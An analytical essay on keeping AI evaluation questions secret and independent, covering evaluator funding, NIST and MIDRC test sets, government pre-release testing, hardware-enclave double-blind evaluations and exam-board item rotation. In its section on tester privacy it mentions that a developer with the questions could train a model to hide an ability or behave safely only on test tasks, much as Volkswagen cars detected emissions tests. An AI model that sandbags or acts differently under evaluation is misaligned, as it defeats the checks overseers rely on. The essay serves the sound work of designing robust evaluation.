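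A validator also needs the developer's cooperation to run its test. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access to a model and in what form, and researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Because of these risks, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for legal protection for independent evaluators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports such protection and values outside evaluators partly because they have no commercial ties to developers. But these evaluators still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the developer can refuse it for later tests.

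In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving independent evaluators "employee-like" access inside their companies, including access to models before release. This would solve many technical problems with access, but it also puts evaluators in daily contact with people whose work they judge, under terms the companies help to set. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings have already begun. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators should, at minimum, keep full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, and accept no payment that depends on the result. These conditions rule out the crudest pressure, but a fixed fee can still influence an evaluator who hopes for another contract.

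The evidence that fees distort AI evaluations is mostly arguments about incentives and comparisons with other industries. The best experiment comes from pollution audits in India. Ho and colleagues cite it as support for third-party audits, but it is better evidence about who should pay for them. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan compared factories that chose and paid their own auditors with factories whose auditors the researchers assigned at random and paid from a central fund. The researchers also rechecked some of the assigned auditors' readings. The assigned auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and their factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Both groups of auditors were outside firms,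 so using an outside firm was clearly not enough to ensure truthful reports.

### Accredited evaluators and a shared fund

American states have begun to regulate who may call themselves an independent AI evaluator. A California law passed in September 2026 lets a state agency officially recognise organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods, but it does not require developers to use them. From 2028, an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly outside audits of catastrophic risks. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers.

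Accreditation does not settle who picks the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues propose taking that choice away from AI companies. One body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed administrator would collect compulsory fees from the companies, assign an evaluator to each job and pay for the work. Evaluators could not sell advice to companies they assess. A protected reserve would fund repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. If a company withheld evidence, the evaluator could report insufficient evidence, so the refusal would not count as a pass.

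This proposal removes the incentive to please a client and the opportunity to shop around, and the Indian experiment supports its central feature. All four of its proponents belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, a field that stands to gain work from it. The proposal would require new legislation, its administrator would become an attractive target for lobbying, and it cannot quickly create more evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies they would audit, and recommends public registers of conflicts and waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers.

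The proposal has a gap in how it handles secret questions. Kalkar and colleagues would give the company the full report and record of its assessment, including confidential material, so it can correct faults before a retest. If that record contains the test questions, the company can tune its system to them, and the evaluator will need new questions for the retest and for any later model from that company.

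## Test sets held by regulators and government laboratories

A government can test AI systems without relying on their developers for fees or future contracts. NIST, the US standards laboratory, has tested face recognition software in this way for more than two decades. It doesn't license the software or set a pass mark, but its results help police forces and other agencies decide what to use. The results also show developers how they compare with their competitors. Patrick Grother, who led the testing, told the privacy association IAPP that developers generally have no idea where they stand without it (IAPP's *This little-known facial recognition accuracy test has big influence*).

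### How NIST tests face recognition

Taking part in NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test is free and open to organisations worldwide. Under the *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), a developer encrypts its software and sends it to NIST, which agrees to keep it confidential and use it only for the test. The software is compiled, so NIST can run it without seeing the source code. NIST first checks that the software gives the same output on sample images as it did on the developer's computers. These samples need not resemble the real test images, so they are little help for tuning.

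NIST runs developers' face recognition software on its own computers, using photographs that it keeps from the developers. In a typical task, the software searches a large database for another photograph of the same person. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, explain that the software may not contact any server. If NIST detects an attempt, it stops all of that developer's tests and deletes the reports. The software must also give the same output for the same input, whatever it has processed before. Grother and Ngan (2017), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Still Face 1:1 Verification*, say that NIST checks for software that breaks this rule.

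NIST lets each developer submit new software only once every four months, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations* page (2016, last updated in 2025). The limit saves computing time and slows developers' efforts to tune their software to the test. At this rate, a developer would need almost nine years to match Meta's 27 attempts on Chatbot Arena.

Luck also matters less in a test this large. If 0.2% of searches fail, the standard error on a million independent searches is about 0.0045 percentage points.

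NIST publishes the results under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without any record of it only before NIST receives its software. The main results pages list each developer's two most recent programs, even if an older one did better, so a developer can't submit many versions and display only the luckiest. A developer can still stop submitting after a lucky result, and software that crashes or runs too slowly may never appear in the tables.

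NIST (2018) reported that 5% of searches failed in its 2010 test, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. Tuning to the test is unlikely to explain the twentyfold drop from 2014 to 2018, because developers had no access to the 26.6 million photographs in the 2018 test. NIST attributes the drop to convolutional neural networks, machine-learning models suited to images, which the whole industry had adopted after 2014.

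The tests are still running, and in August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised that it had come first in most scenarios in the latest round, including a search of 12 million identities. A high rank evidently has commercial value, although NIST requires developers who cite their results to add that NIST does not endorse any product. Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* notes that some observers think the tests represent laboratory conditions better than the imperfect conditions in which agencies collect images.

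### Medical images in the United States and China

The FDA cleared Aidoc's program based on scans that Aidoc held. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) is building a collection that could provide an independent test. According to *MIDRC-MetricTree*, a US government research institute funds MIDRC, the University of Chicago hosts it, and three professional societies lead it. The FDA does not run MIDRC, though FDA scientists helped develop its method for setting images aside.

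*Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023) describes how MIDRC divides new images from hospitals between a public collection and a hidden one. MIDRC groups the patients by hospital, type of scan, COVID-19 status, race, age, sex and ethnicity. Within each group, it randomly assigns about 80% of patients to the public collection and 20% to the hidden one. All of a patient's images go into the same collection, including any that arrive later. In simulations with 5,000 patients, this method matched the two collections more closely than a simple random split did, except for very small groups.

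For each test, MIDRC plans to draw a random sample of hidden cases that suits the program's purpose, and to report only summary results. Two random samples of 300 cases from a pool of 29,000 would share about three. The overlap would be larger for a rare condition, because fewer cases would qualify. Baughan and colleagues do not set a limit on how many times a developer may take the test.

The hidden cases also come from the same hospitals as the public ones. A program trained on the public collection could therefore pass and still do badly at a hospital with different scanners or patients. MIDRC intends to vary the mix of patients in its samples to test for this, but varying age or race does not replace testing on images from new hospitals.

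In January 2023 MIDRC (2023) listed about 20,000 imaging studies under the heading "FDA Sequestered for Product Validation", and by September it had more than 29,000. But there is little sign that anyone has used them to get a product approved. *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025) still described this part of the collection as being for "future use" in FDA approvals.

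Their own contest used other cases that MIDRC had temporarily withheld. Entrants submitted nine programs that rated the severity of COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and the organisers ran them on 814 hidden cases. MIDRC also planned a mock FDA submission with the team that came second. No FDA decision appears to have relied on the hidden collection so far, probably in part because the FDA accepts makers' own test sets, which leaves makers little reason to risk a harder test.

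FDA scientists have also worked on a test set of breast cancer slides annotated by pathologists. Dudgeon and Gallas describe it in *Project Description and Pilot Study for A Pathologist-Annotated AI/ML Validation Dataset*. They planned to ask the FDA to qualify it as an official development tool. If the FDA did so, developers could use it in their applications "without additional documentation", according to *Initial interactions with the FDA*. This would give developers better reference annotations and save them work, but the slides would not stay secret if developers ran the tests themselves.

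China has a clearer example of a government laboratory that holds a medical test set. *Development and Application of a Standardized Testset* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of retinal photographs collected from 11 hospitals to test programs that diagnose diabetic eye disease. The team worked mainly at the National Institutes for Food and Drug Control, a state laboratory. Annotators had to pass an exam before labelling the images, and other experts reviewed their labels and settled disagreements. The laboratory then ran programs from several developers on the same set.

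### What governments hold for general-purpose AI

CAISI, part of NIST, and the UK's AI Security Institute test some general-purpose models before release, normally with the developer's agreement. Some of their questions are private. When CAISI's predecessor and the UK institute tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, CAISI's predecessor used public hacking challenges, and the UK institute also used challenges it had developed privately. In 2025 CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek partly on private benchmarks it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

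The European Commission's AI Office has more legal power. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows it to evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act does not require the AI Office to build a test set, and access to a model is of limited use without good test questions.

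Before Chinese authorities register a public chatbot, they run their own tests in addition to those that providers run with their own question banks. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials from local branches of the internet regulator put batches of questions to each model, many about politically sensitive subjects. Secrecy left one AI company unsure what standard it had to meet. An employee said that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, so the company had to guess what to change.

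In June 2026 US President Donald Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. It called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to these models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Brennan Center (2026) calls the department's original measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using one of the models, Claude Fable 5. OpenAI then agreed to limit GPT-5.6's initial release to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to making this process permanent.

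The order says that it does not create a licensing system, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) and *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) argue that it created one in practice. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), the administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that it was still refusing to release information that month.

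The government could keep its test questions secret and still publish its test plans and results, as NIST does for face recognition. Unless it publishes these for the new framework, outsiders can't tell whether it applies a consistent test or decides each case separately. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the government's interventions up to June as case by case and without clear rules.

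### Holding a test set and making rules for its holder

A regulator can require a test without holding the questions, and most of the arrangements above involve some division of the work:

| Role of the public body | Example | Who holds the questions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the test set and runs the test | NIST's face recognition tests | NIST | Needs its own data, staff and computers |
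| Pays another organisation to hold it | MIDRC | MIDRC | Developers may have no reason to use it |
| Approves a test set for developers to use | The proposed breast cancer set | Possibly each developer | Developers can tune to it |
| Sets rules for the developer's own test | The FDA's review of Aidoc | The developer | The developer chooses the cases |
| Can order an evaluation | The EU's AI Office | The AI Office or its experts | Needs suitable questions when the time comes |

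Rules are much cheaper than a test set, especially for a regulator with hundreds of different products to assess. The same rules can cover programs for strokes, fractures and breast cancer, but each program needs its own test images. China's device regulator also relies on rules, although a state laboratory holds the test set for eye disease. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* describes guidance that suggests makers test their own programs on rare or unusual cases, where applicable.

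A regulator that makes rules can also inspect whoever holds the test set, but like any auditor, it has to rely on the holder's records. A regulator that holds the test set knows directly how many times it ran the test. It still has to prevent leaks by its own staff, and an outsider should be able to inspect its records too.

### Where a public holder has an advantage

Legal power matters most when a developer does not want to take part. Unlike a validator, the AI Office can fine a developer that refuses access. The US government's legal position is less certain. Just Security argues that compulsory review before release would need authority under an existing law or a new one from Congress. Export controls let the government stop Anthropic from offering a model to foreigners, but the power to restrict a release is not the same as a right to test the model.

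Governments can also use test material that nobody else may hold. Some of NIST's tests include images of child abuse, because investigators need software that can recognise the victims. Grother and colleagues warn developers that possessing such images is illegal in most jurisdictions, so a private company could not easily build this test. A test of whether a model reveals classified weapons information would raise the same difficulty.

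This access raises an ethical problem. Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals* reports objections to NIST's use of photographs of exploited children, visa applicants and people under arrest without their consent. NIST replied that other agencies had collected the images for their own missions, which doesn't answer the objection.

A government can put competing products through the same test, which buyers would struggle to arrange. NIST, for example, tests software that estimates age from a photograph. Some shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age, so a program that judges a 17-year-old to be over 25 would let that person buy alcohol without a check. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, updated August 2025) found that one program made this mistake for 1.9% of 17-year-olds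 and another for 52.2%.

They also broke down the results by sex and region of birth. One program from Innovatrics made the mistake for about 20% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and about 1% of those born in Eastern Europe. A buyer looking only at the program's average error could easily miss this difference.

NIST also has no product to sell, so it can publish results that reflect badly on the whole industry. In 2019 it tested nearly 200 face recognition programs on more than 18 million images and found that the accuracy of most of them varied between demographic groups. A developer would have had little reason to publish such a comparison, particularly if its own program did badly. However, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, which use face recognition, have supported NIST's tests and supplied photographs. These agencies have good reason to want accurate scores, but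 they may also influence which uses NIST tests first.

### Delays, shortages and political pressure

Government tests can fall behind the technology. Until 2017, NIST tested face recognition only every two to four years, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). A buyer who relied on the 2014 results in early 2018 would have expected about 4% of searches to fail, but NIST soon reported a rate of 0.2%. Companies asked for more frequent tests, and NIST began accepting software at any time, at first for only one kind of task. General-purpose models change even faster, so testing them every few years would be almost useless.

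Relying on one laboratory also means all testing can stop at once. In summer 2025 NIST closed its face recognition, face analysis and iris programmes until September 8 to upgrade its computers and add new datasets (Biometric Update, *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*, 2025). A short closure does little harm to a public ranking, but if the law had required a NIST pass before every sale, this one would have kept new products off the market. A regulator could avoid this by approving a second laboratory in advance, provided both used comparable questions.

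Finding experts is another bottleneck. MIDRC had plenty of X-rays for its contest but no severity scores for an answer key. Armato and colleagues needed 22 volunteer radiologists to provide them, and one volunteer scored 1,163 cases while another scored only two. Three radiologists scored each test case. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.68 and 0.74, so even experts often gave different answers. A government institute that needs hackers or virologists to write questions must also compete with AI companies, which want the same people and can usually pay them more.

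The most serious objection to giving one government control of both the test and the release decision is the risk of political pressure. The James Madison Institute, which opposes heavy regulation, argues that an administration could demand concessions from a developer in return for approval. These might start as reasonable safety measures and later extend to what a model may say. China's registration tests already cover political speech.

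The withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows why the concern also applies to the United States. The government and Anthropic had been disputing military uses of Claude for months. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the withdrawal had more to do with this dispute than with safety, though it agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe models. The timing alone can't prove this opinion, but the government has not published a test result that would let outsiders judge whether the model was unusually dangerous.

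Courts have ruled on another part of the dispute, the government's labeling of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such label was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld a parallel label under a different law (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). Neither decision settles why the models were withdrawn, but the California ruling makes it harder to dismiss the risk that a government will use its powers against a developer it dislikes.

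Publishing the pass mark and every result before deciding on a release would make such interference easier to detect. A separate testing body with secure funding would also help, because a minister who could overrule its results would still find it harder to change them.

Each government also tests for what worries it most. The American order is mainly about cybersecurity, while much of China's standard concerns political content and discrimination. A model could therefore pass one country's test and fail the other's. Some differences are unavoidable because countries have different laws and languages. But if several governments test for the same ability, such as finding weaknesses in software, developers have to prepare for several tests and buyers may be unable to compare the results. Governments could agree on how to measure that ability and each keep their own secret questions, so that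 a leak in one country would not spoil the test everywhere.

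## Running a secret test on a secret model

A regulator, validator or buyer that keeps the test questions secret still has to put them to the model. Most commercial models run on the developer's own servers, where the developer can read any question that arrives. The developer could hand the model over instead, but then the tester could copy it. A trained model is largely a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, so developers have good reason to guard the file.

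### Five ways to run the test

The last arrangement in this table uses an enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything it works on so that even the computer's owner cannot read it.

| Arrangement | Who can read the questions, besides the tester | Who can copy the weights, besides the developer | Main cost | Whom or what the parties have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | The developer | Nobody | Usage fees | The developer |
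| Interface with a no-logging contract | The developer, while the test runs | Nobody | Fees and legal work | The developer's staff and systems |
| Developer submits its software to the tester | Nobody, unless the software sends them out | The tester | The tester's own computers | The tester and the software |
| Submitted software runs on an isolated machine | Whoever runs the machine | Whoever runs the machine | Computers and staff to run everything offline | Whoever runs the machine |
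| Hardware enclave | Nobody | Nobody | Legal work and code review | The chip maker, the cloud company and the software inside |

Researchers have given AI developers many test items through ordinary use of their models. *TRUCE* cites a survey which found that 42% of the research papers it reviewed may have sent test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under terms that did not rule out training on it. The survey counted 4.7 million items sent, from 263 benchmarks, but outsiders don't know how many OpenAI used.

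A no-logging contract, or zero-data-retention agreement, obliges the developer not to keep the questions after the model has answered them. The questions still reach the developer's servers in readable form. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, point out that this protection requires the developer not to change its policy later and everyone who handles the data to follow it without mistakes. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write for Google DeepMind that such contracts have long kept outside prompts confidential. That may be true, but a tester would have trouble detecting a breach.

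A developer that submits its software for testing, as face recognition companies do to NIST, takes on the risk that would otherwise fall on the test's owner. Open-weight models don't carry this risk because anyone can already download them. Developers of closed models rarely agree to submit them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark.

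Submitted software could also send the questions back to its developer. Kaggle prevents this by running entrants' models on machines without network access. Whoever runs such a machine can see both the model and the questions, so the developer and the test's owner might prefer to have a neutral third party run it. Bucknall and colleagues note that this needs no new technology, but that developers would have to give up some control over the evaluation. A third party that stored the weights of several leading models would also be an obvious target for thieves.

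### The cost of enclaves and encryption

Enclaves were recently too slow for large tests. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype on an Amazon enclave that couldn't use graphics chips, which normally run AI models. Running a small Llama model there cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed one scored 58.9% on the graphics chip. With a gap like that, the compressed model could fail a test that the uncompressed model, which the customer would be buying, would pass.

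Graphics chips with their own enclaves have removed most of this slowdown. *TRUCE* timed Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, on 5,153 items. Each item took 0.0530 seconds on an ordinary machine and 0.0535 seconds on the same kind of machine with Nvidia's H100 chip in its protected mode.

It also tested a purely cryptographic method, which doesn't require trust in a chip maker. The developer's and tester's computers exchange scrambled messages to compute the score together without revealing either side's secrets to the other. Each item took about 12.3 seconds, so the whole set would take nearly 18 hours instead of under 5 minutes, and the computers would exchange about 199 terabytes of data. Both sides also have to know the model's architecture (the layout of its parts), which many developers keep secret. The method might be practical for a test of a few hundred short questions, but for now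 it looks impractical for long programming tasks on a much larger model.

### ARC Prize's three tiers

A test maker doesn't have to choose one level of secrecy for all its items. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, sorts its tasks by who will receive them:

- Anyone can download the public tasks and use them for practice.
- The foundation sends the semi-private tasks to commercial models through the developers' interfaces. It requires a zero-data-retention agreement from every provider.
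- Only a few trusted parties can see the private tasks. The foundation uses them to rank entries in a competition for open-source programs.

ARC Prize chose the name "semi-private" because it accepts that sending tasks to outside servers may leak some of them over time. The famous result for OpenAI's o3 came from the semi-private test rather than the fully private one, which Bucknall and colleagues attribute to the risk of exposing the tasks. The foundation limits the damage from leaks by releasing a new version of the test roughly every year. It also keeps web search off during tests, since a model's searches could put the tasks online. A run may cost up to $10,000, and the foundation does only one run per result.

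It also treats a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. This makes sense for ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier and a leak would raise the lower semi-private score. But the gap also narrows when models solve nearly everything in both sets. On ARC-AGI-3, the semi-private tasks are easier, so a leak would widen the gap.

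The middle tier suits a leaderboard whose tasks last about a year. It suits a licensing test less well, particularly if each item is a scan that three radiologists had to read. The private tier would protect those scans better, but ARC Prize can use it because its competitors agree to make their programs public. A company selling a closed model would not agree to that, and enclaves are meant for that case.

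### Google DeepMind's double-blind evaluation

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced two tests in which the testers could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the testers' prompts. Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

The first test used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. It checks how a system responds to requests for help with things like violent crime, cyberattacks and chemical weapons. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, each language has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test. For the pilot, MLCommons supplied prompts from its reserve set. Most members of MLCommons' own working groups hadn't seen these prompts, and the companies that wrote them had signed strict non-disclosure agreements.

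In the first test, AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the MLCommons prompts, decrypted the responses and had its staff judge them. In the second test, the Singapore AI Safety Institute held and used its own prompts, which try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. The nonprofit OpenMined provided PySyft, the software that coordinated both tests.

The method relies on a secret number that the manufacturer builds into each chip. The chip uses it to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

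1. One party rents a machine with an enclave from a cloud company. That party can switch the enclave off, but has no other special power over it.
2. The enclave produces an attestation, a signed proof of which software is running inside it. The proof contains a digital fingerprint of each layer of software. Each party checks the signature, makes sure that the proof is new and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects.
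3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The tester uploads the prompts and the code for the evaluation. Everything travels over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave. If the two programs have to fit together closely, the parties can exchange mock versions beforehand.
4. Each party reads the other's code and decides whether to approve it. A party may black out lines that contain trade secrets, but a checking program then has to confirm that those lines use only operations from an approved list. Adding two tables of numbers could be on the list, while anything that sends data over a network could not.
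5. Once both parties have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever of them they agreed on. It then shuts down and destroys the temporary key that encrypted its memory.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google saw neither the prompts nor Gemini's responses in the pilot. Trask and colleagues give no scores and do not say how many prompts they used, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure, not about Gemini's safety.

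### Limits of the pilot

The fourth step did not fully work. Gemini's code uses some of Google's proprietary functions, and replacing them all with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. The testers therefore could not inspect all of the code or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it, but without the check it had to take Google's word that hidden code wouldn't copy the prompts out of the enclave.

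Google also had too many roles in the pilot. It owned the model and ran the cloud, and its own service signed and verified the attestation. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not conspire against them. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly from its source code to confirm its fingerprint, because each build includes private signing keys. A tester worried about deliberate cheating should rent the enclave from a company unrelated to the developer and verify the chip's signature independently.

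Even a valid attestation covers only the software that the enclave fingerprints. The security company Trail of Bits audited Meta's system for running AI on WhatsApp messages inside enclaves. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 problems, eight of them severe. In one case, the system loaded settings files after taking the fingerprint. A malicious employee could have used those files to make the enclave run harmful code, and the attestation would still have looked normal.

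The pilot was also small, running Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single H100. The largest models have trillions of parameters and need many chips. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the timing of messages between those chips could reveal details of the model.

That earlier work, a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI institute, also shows that computing takes up little of the time. The participants tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of public data. With everyone on one call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which the computers needed 1 minute and 11 seconds. In the 2026 pilot, too, legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing, which the enclave slows by less than 5%. Testers and developers should be able to reduce much of this work by agreeing on standard contracts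 and code, but somebody will still have to review every change.

The arrangement makes an accidental leak much less likely than a no-logging contract does, because the prompts are never in readable form on an ordinary Google server. It gives less assurance against a developer that sets out to steal the questions, because of the uninspected code and Google's part in the attestation.

### Proof that customers get the tested model

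A developer could submit one model for testing and sell another. Schnabl and colleagues designed their system to expose this. Their enclave fingerprints the model, the test code and the questions, then publishes a signed record of the fingerprints and the test result in a public log. When a customer later uses the model, a second enclave runs it only if its fingerprint matches the one in the log. A regulator that accepted only results recorded in the log could also use it to count a developer's attempts.

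The customer's enclave would have to run for as long as the product is in use, which costs far more than one protected test. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running a test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes the result harder to fake but weakens secrecy, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose the model and the questions.

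### Whether testers need privacy too

Most proposals for outside testing try to protect the developer's model. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the tester's secrets need protection too. They call it a mutual privacy problem when each side needs something that the other wants to keep secret. The tester may need to know how the developer trained the model, or to have a version without safeguards. The developer wants assurance that the tester is staying within agreed limits and storing everything securely. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the test, which would reveal the questions.

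They give two reasons besides contamination for hiding the questions. Questions about hacking or weapons can be dangerous in themselves. And a developer that knows the test method can prepare for it, as Volkswagen did when it programmed cars to recognise an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position. An AI developer wouldn't need such a trick, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that a developer with the questions could train a model to hide an ability, or to behave safely, only on those tasks.

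Bucknall and colleagues think current practice neglects the tester because most outside testing is voluntary. A developer that dislikes a tester's terms can walk away, so the developer's secrets are strongly protected while the tester has to rely on a promise. This explanation is persuasive for research institutes that depend on a developer's goodwill, but a regulator with legal powers or a buyer with a large contract can insist on better terms.

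There is a reasonable case for letting the developer see more of the test. After the evaluation group now called METR tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can give testers more information about the model without learning the questions, even if testers then waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knew. The developer's engineers could also use mock questions to fix technical problems before the real test.

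Sculley and colleagues are stricter about secrecy. They would treat any test as leaked as soon as someone puts it online or sends it "over the wire" to a model. They consider no developer's promise reliable enough, so they want testers to use new tasks each time and test many systems on them at once. One competition they describe froze the entrants' programs for three months and then tested them on software bugs reported in the meantime. Another asked entrants to predict protein functions that no laboratory had yet determined. Sculley and colleagues did this work at Kaggle, which runs such competitions and belongs to Google, so they have an interest in the remedy. But the examples show that a test can be leak-proof when the answers don't exist yet.

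For an acceptance decision, their rule seems right when the questions go through a developer's interface, with or without a contract, because the tester can't verify what happens to the questions afterwards. But the rule uses up questions quickly. If every test used up 1,000 of AILuminate's private prompts, the 12,000 in each language would last for twelve tests.

Applied literally, the rule would also retire questions that reached the model only inside an enclave. That is too strict if the tester has inspected all the code and someone other than the developer has verified the attestation. The Gemini pilot met neither condition, so a cautious holder might keep the pilot's prompts for testing other companies' models but not Google's. In either case, adaptive overfitting remains possible if the developer learns its scores.

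### What an enclave cannot show about the questions

An attestation can prove that a particular program ran on particular files, but not that the questions were any good. If the answer key is wrong, the enclave will sign a wrong score, and fewer people will be able to notice because the test is secret. OpenAI's engineers found the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified by reading them, and an enclave is designed to keep the developer from reading the tasks.

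Sound questions can also support a weaker conclusion than the score suggests. MLCommons warns that a good result on AILuminate does not mean a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weaknesses. The prompts were written by experts, not taken from real users, and the results vary considerably with the choice of prompts and with errors in the automatic grading. These limits still apply when the same prompts are run in an enclave.

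*TRUCE* proposes a way to check a secret test set without revealing all of it. The owner first publishes a digital fingerprint of every item. An auditor then picks 100 items at random, and the owner has to reveal exactly those, because any substitute would have the wrong fingerprint. If more than 5% of the set were faulty, the chance of finding no faulty items would be less than 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. During the real test, the enclave can compare the questions with the published fingerprints, so the owner can't swap in a different set after the audit.

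The audit exposes 100 questions to one more person, and it works only if the auditor can recognise a faulty item. For Aidoc's test, that would mean paying more radiologists to read the scans again. Simple checks, such as a search for duplicate items, can run inside the enclave and reveal only their result. But someone who understands the job the system will do must still be allowed to read the questions and decide whether they measure what a buyer or regulator needs to know.

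## Rotating the questions: what exam boards do and what carries over to AI

Questions become less secret each time the holder uses them, so the holder has to keep replacing them without making the test easier or harder to pass. Exam boards have done this for decades but have had some expensive failures, often because they reused questions that were no longer secret.

### How exam boards protect their questions

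Writing exam questions is slow work. *Was the SAT Leaked?* (Gewertz, 2018) explains that writers draft and revise each question, and the board tries it out on students before using it. The trial shows how hard the question is and whether strong students do better on it than weak ones. If they don't, the question may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. Boards often hide trial questions among the scored ones so that students try equally hard on both.

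The board then assembles the items into several versions of the test, called forms, so that a leak of one form does not spoil the others. With paper exams, a board can control how many people see an item by limiting how often it reuses a form and how often a candidate may retake the test. *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm* (1993), a report from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), explains that computerised tests need other methods because candidates can take them at almost any time.

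The problem is worst in adaptive tests, where a computer chooses each question to suit the candidate's answers so far, because the most informative questions come up again and again. In *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, Han (2018) simulated 2,000 people who each answered 20 questions from a pool of 400. When the computer always chose the most informative question, at least half of the pool was never used.

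A common remedy is the Sympson-Hetter method, which sometimes withholds a popular item at random:

1. The board sets a limit on the share of candidates who may see any one item, such as 20%.
2. It simulates many tests and counts how often the computer selects each item. Suppose it selects one item for 50% of candidates.
3. The board divides the limit by this rate to get the item's exposure parameter, 0.20/0.50 = 0.4. Items selected for fewer than 20% of candidates get a parameter of 1.
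4. It repeats the simulation with these parameters. Candidates who miss the popular item get a different one, which may now exceed the limit itself. The board adjusts the parameters until no item does.
5. In the real test, each time the computer selects an item, it draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the item's parameter, the candidate sees the item. Otherwise the computer moves on to the next best item and draws again.

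The board has to recalculate the parameters after any change to the pool, even one new question. Strict limits also make scores less accurate, because candidates more often get a second-best question. *Conditional item-exposure control in adaptive testing using item-ineligibility probabilities* describes a related method that kept exposure below 2.5% at each level of ability on an adaptive version of the American law school entrance exam, with some loss of accuracy.

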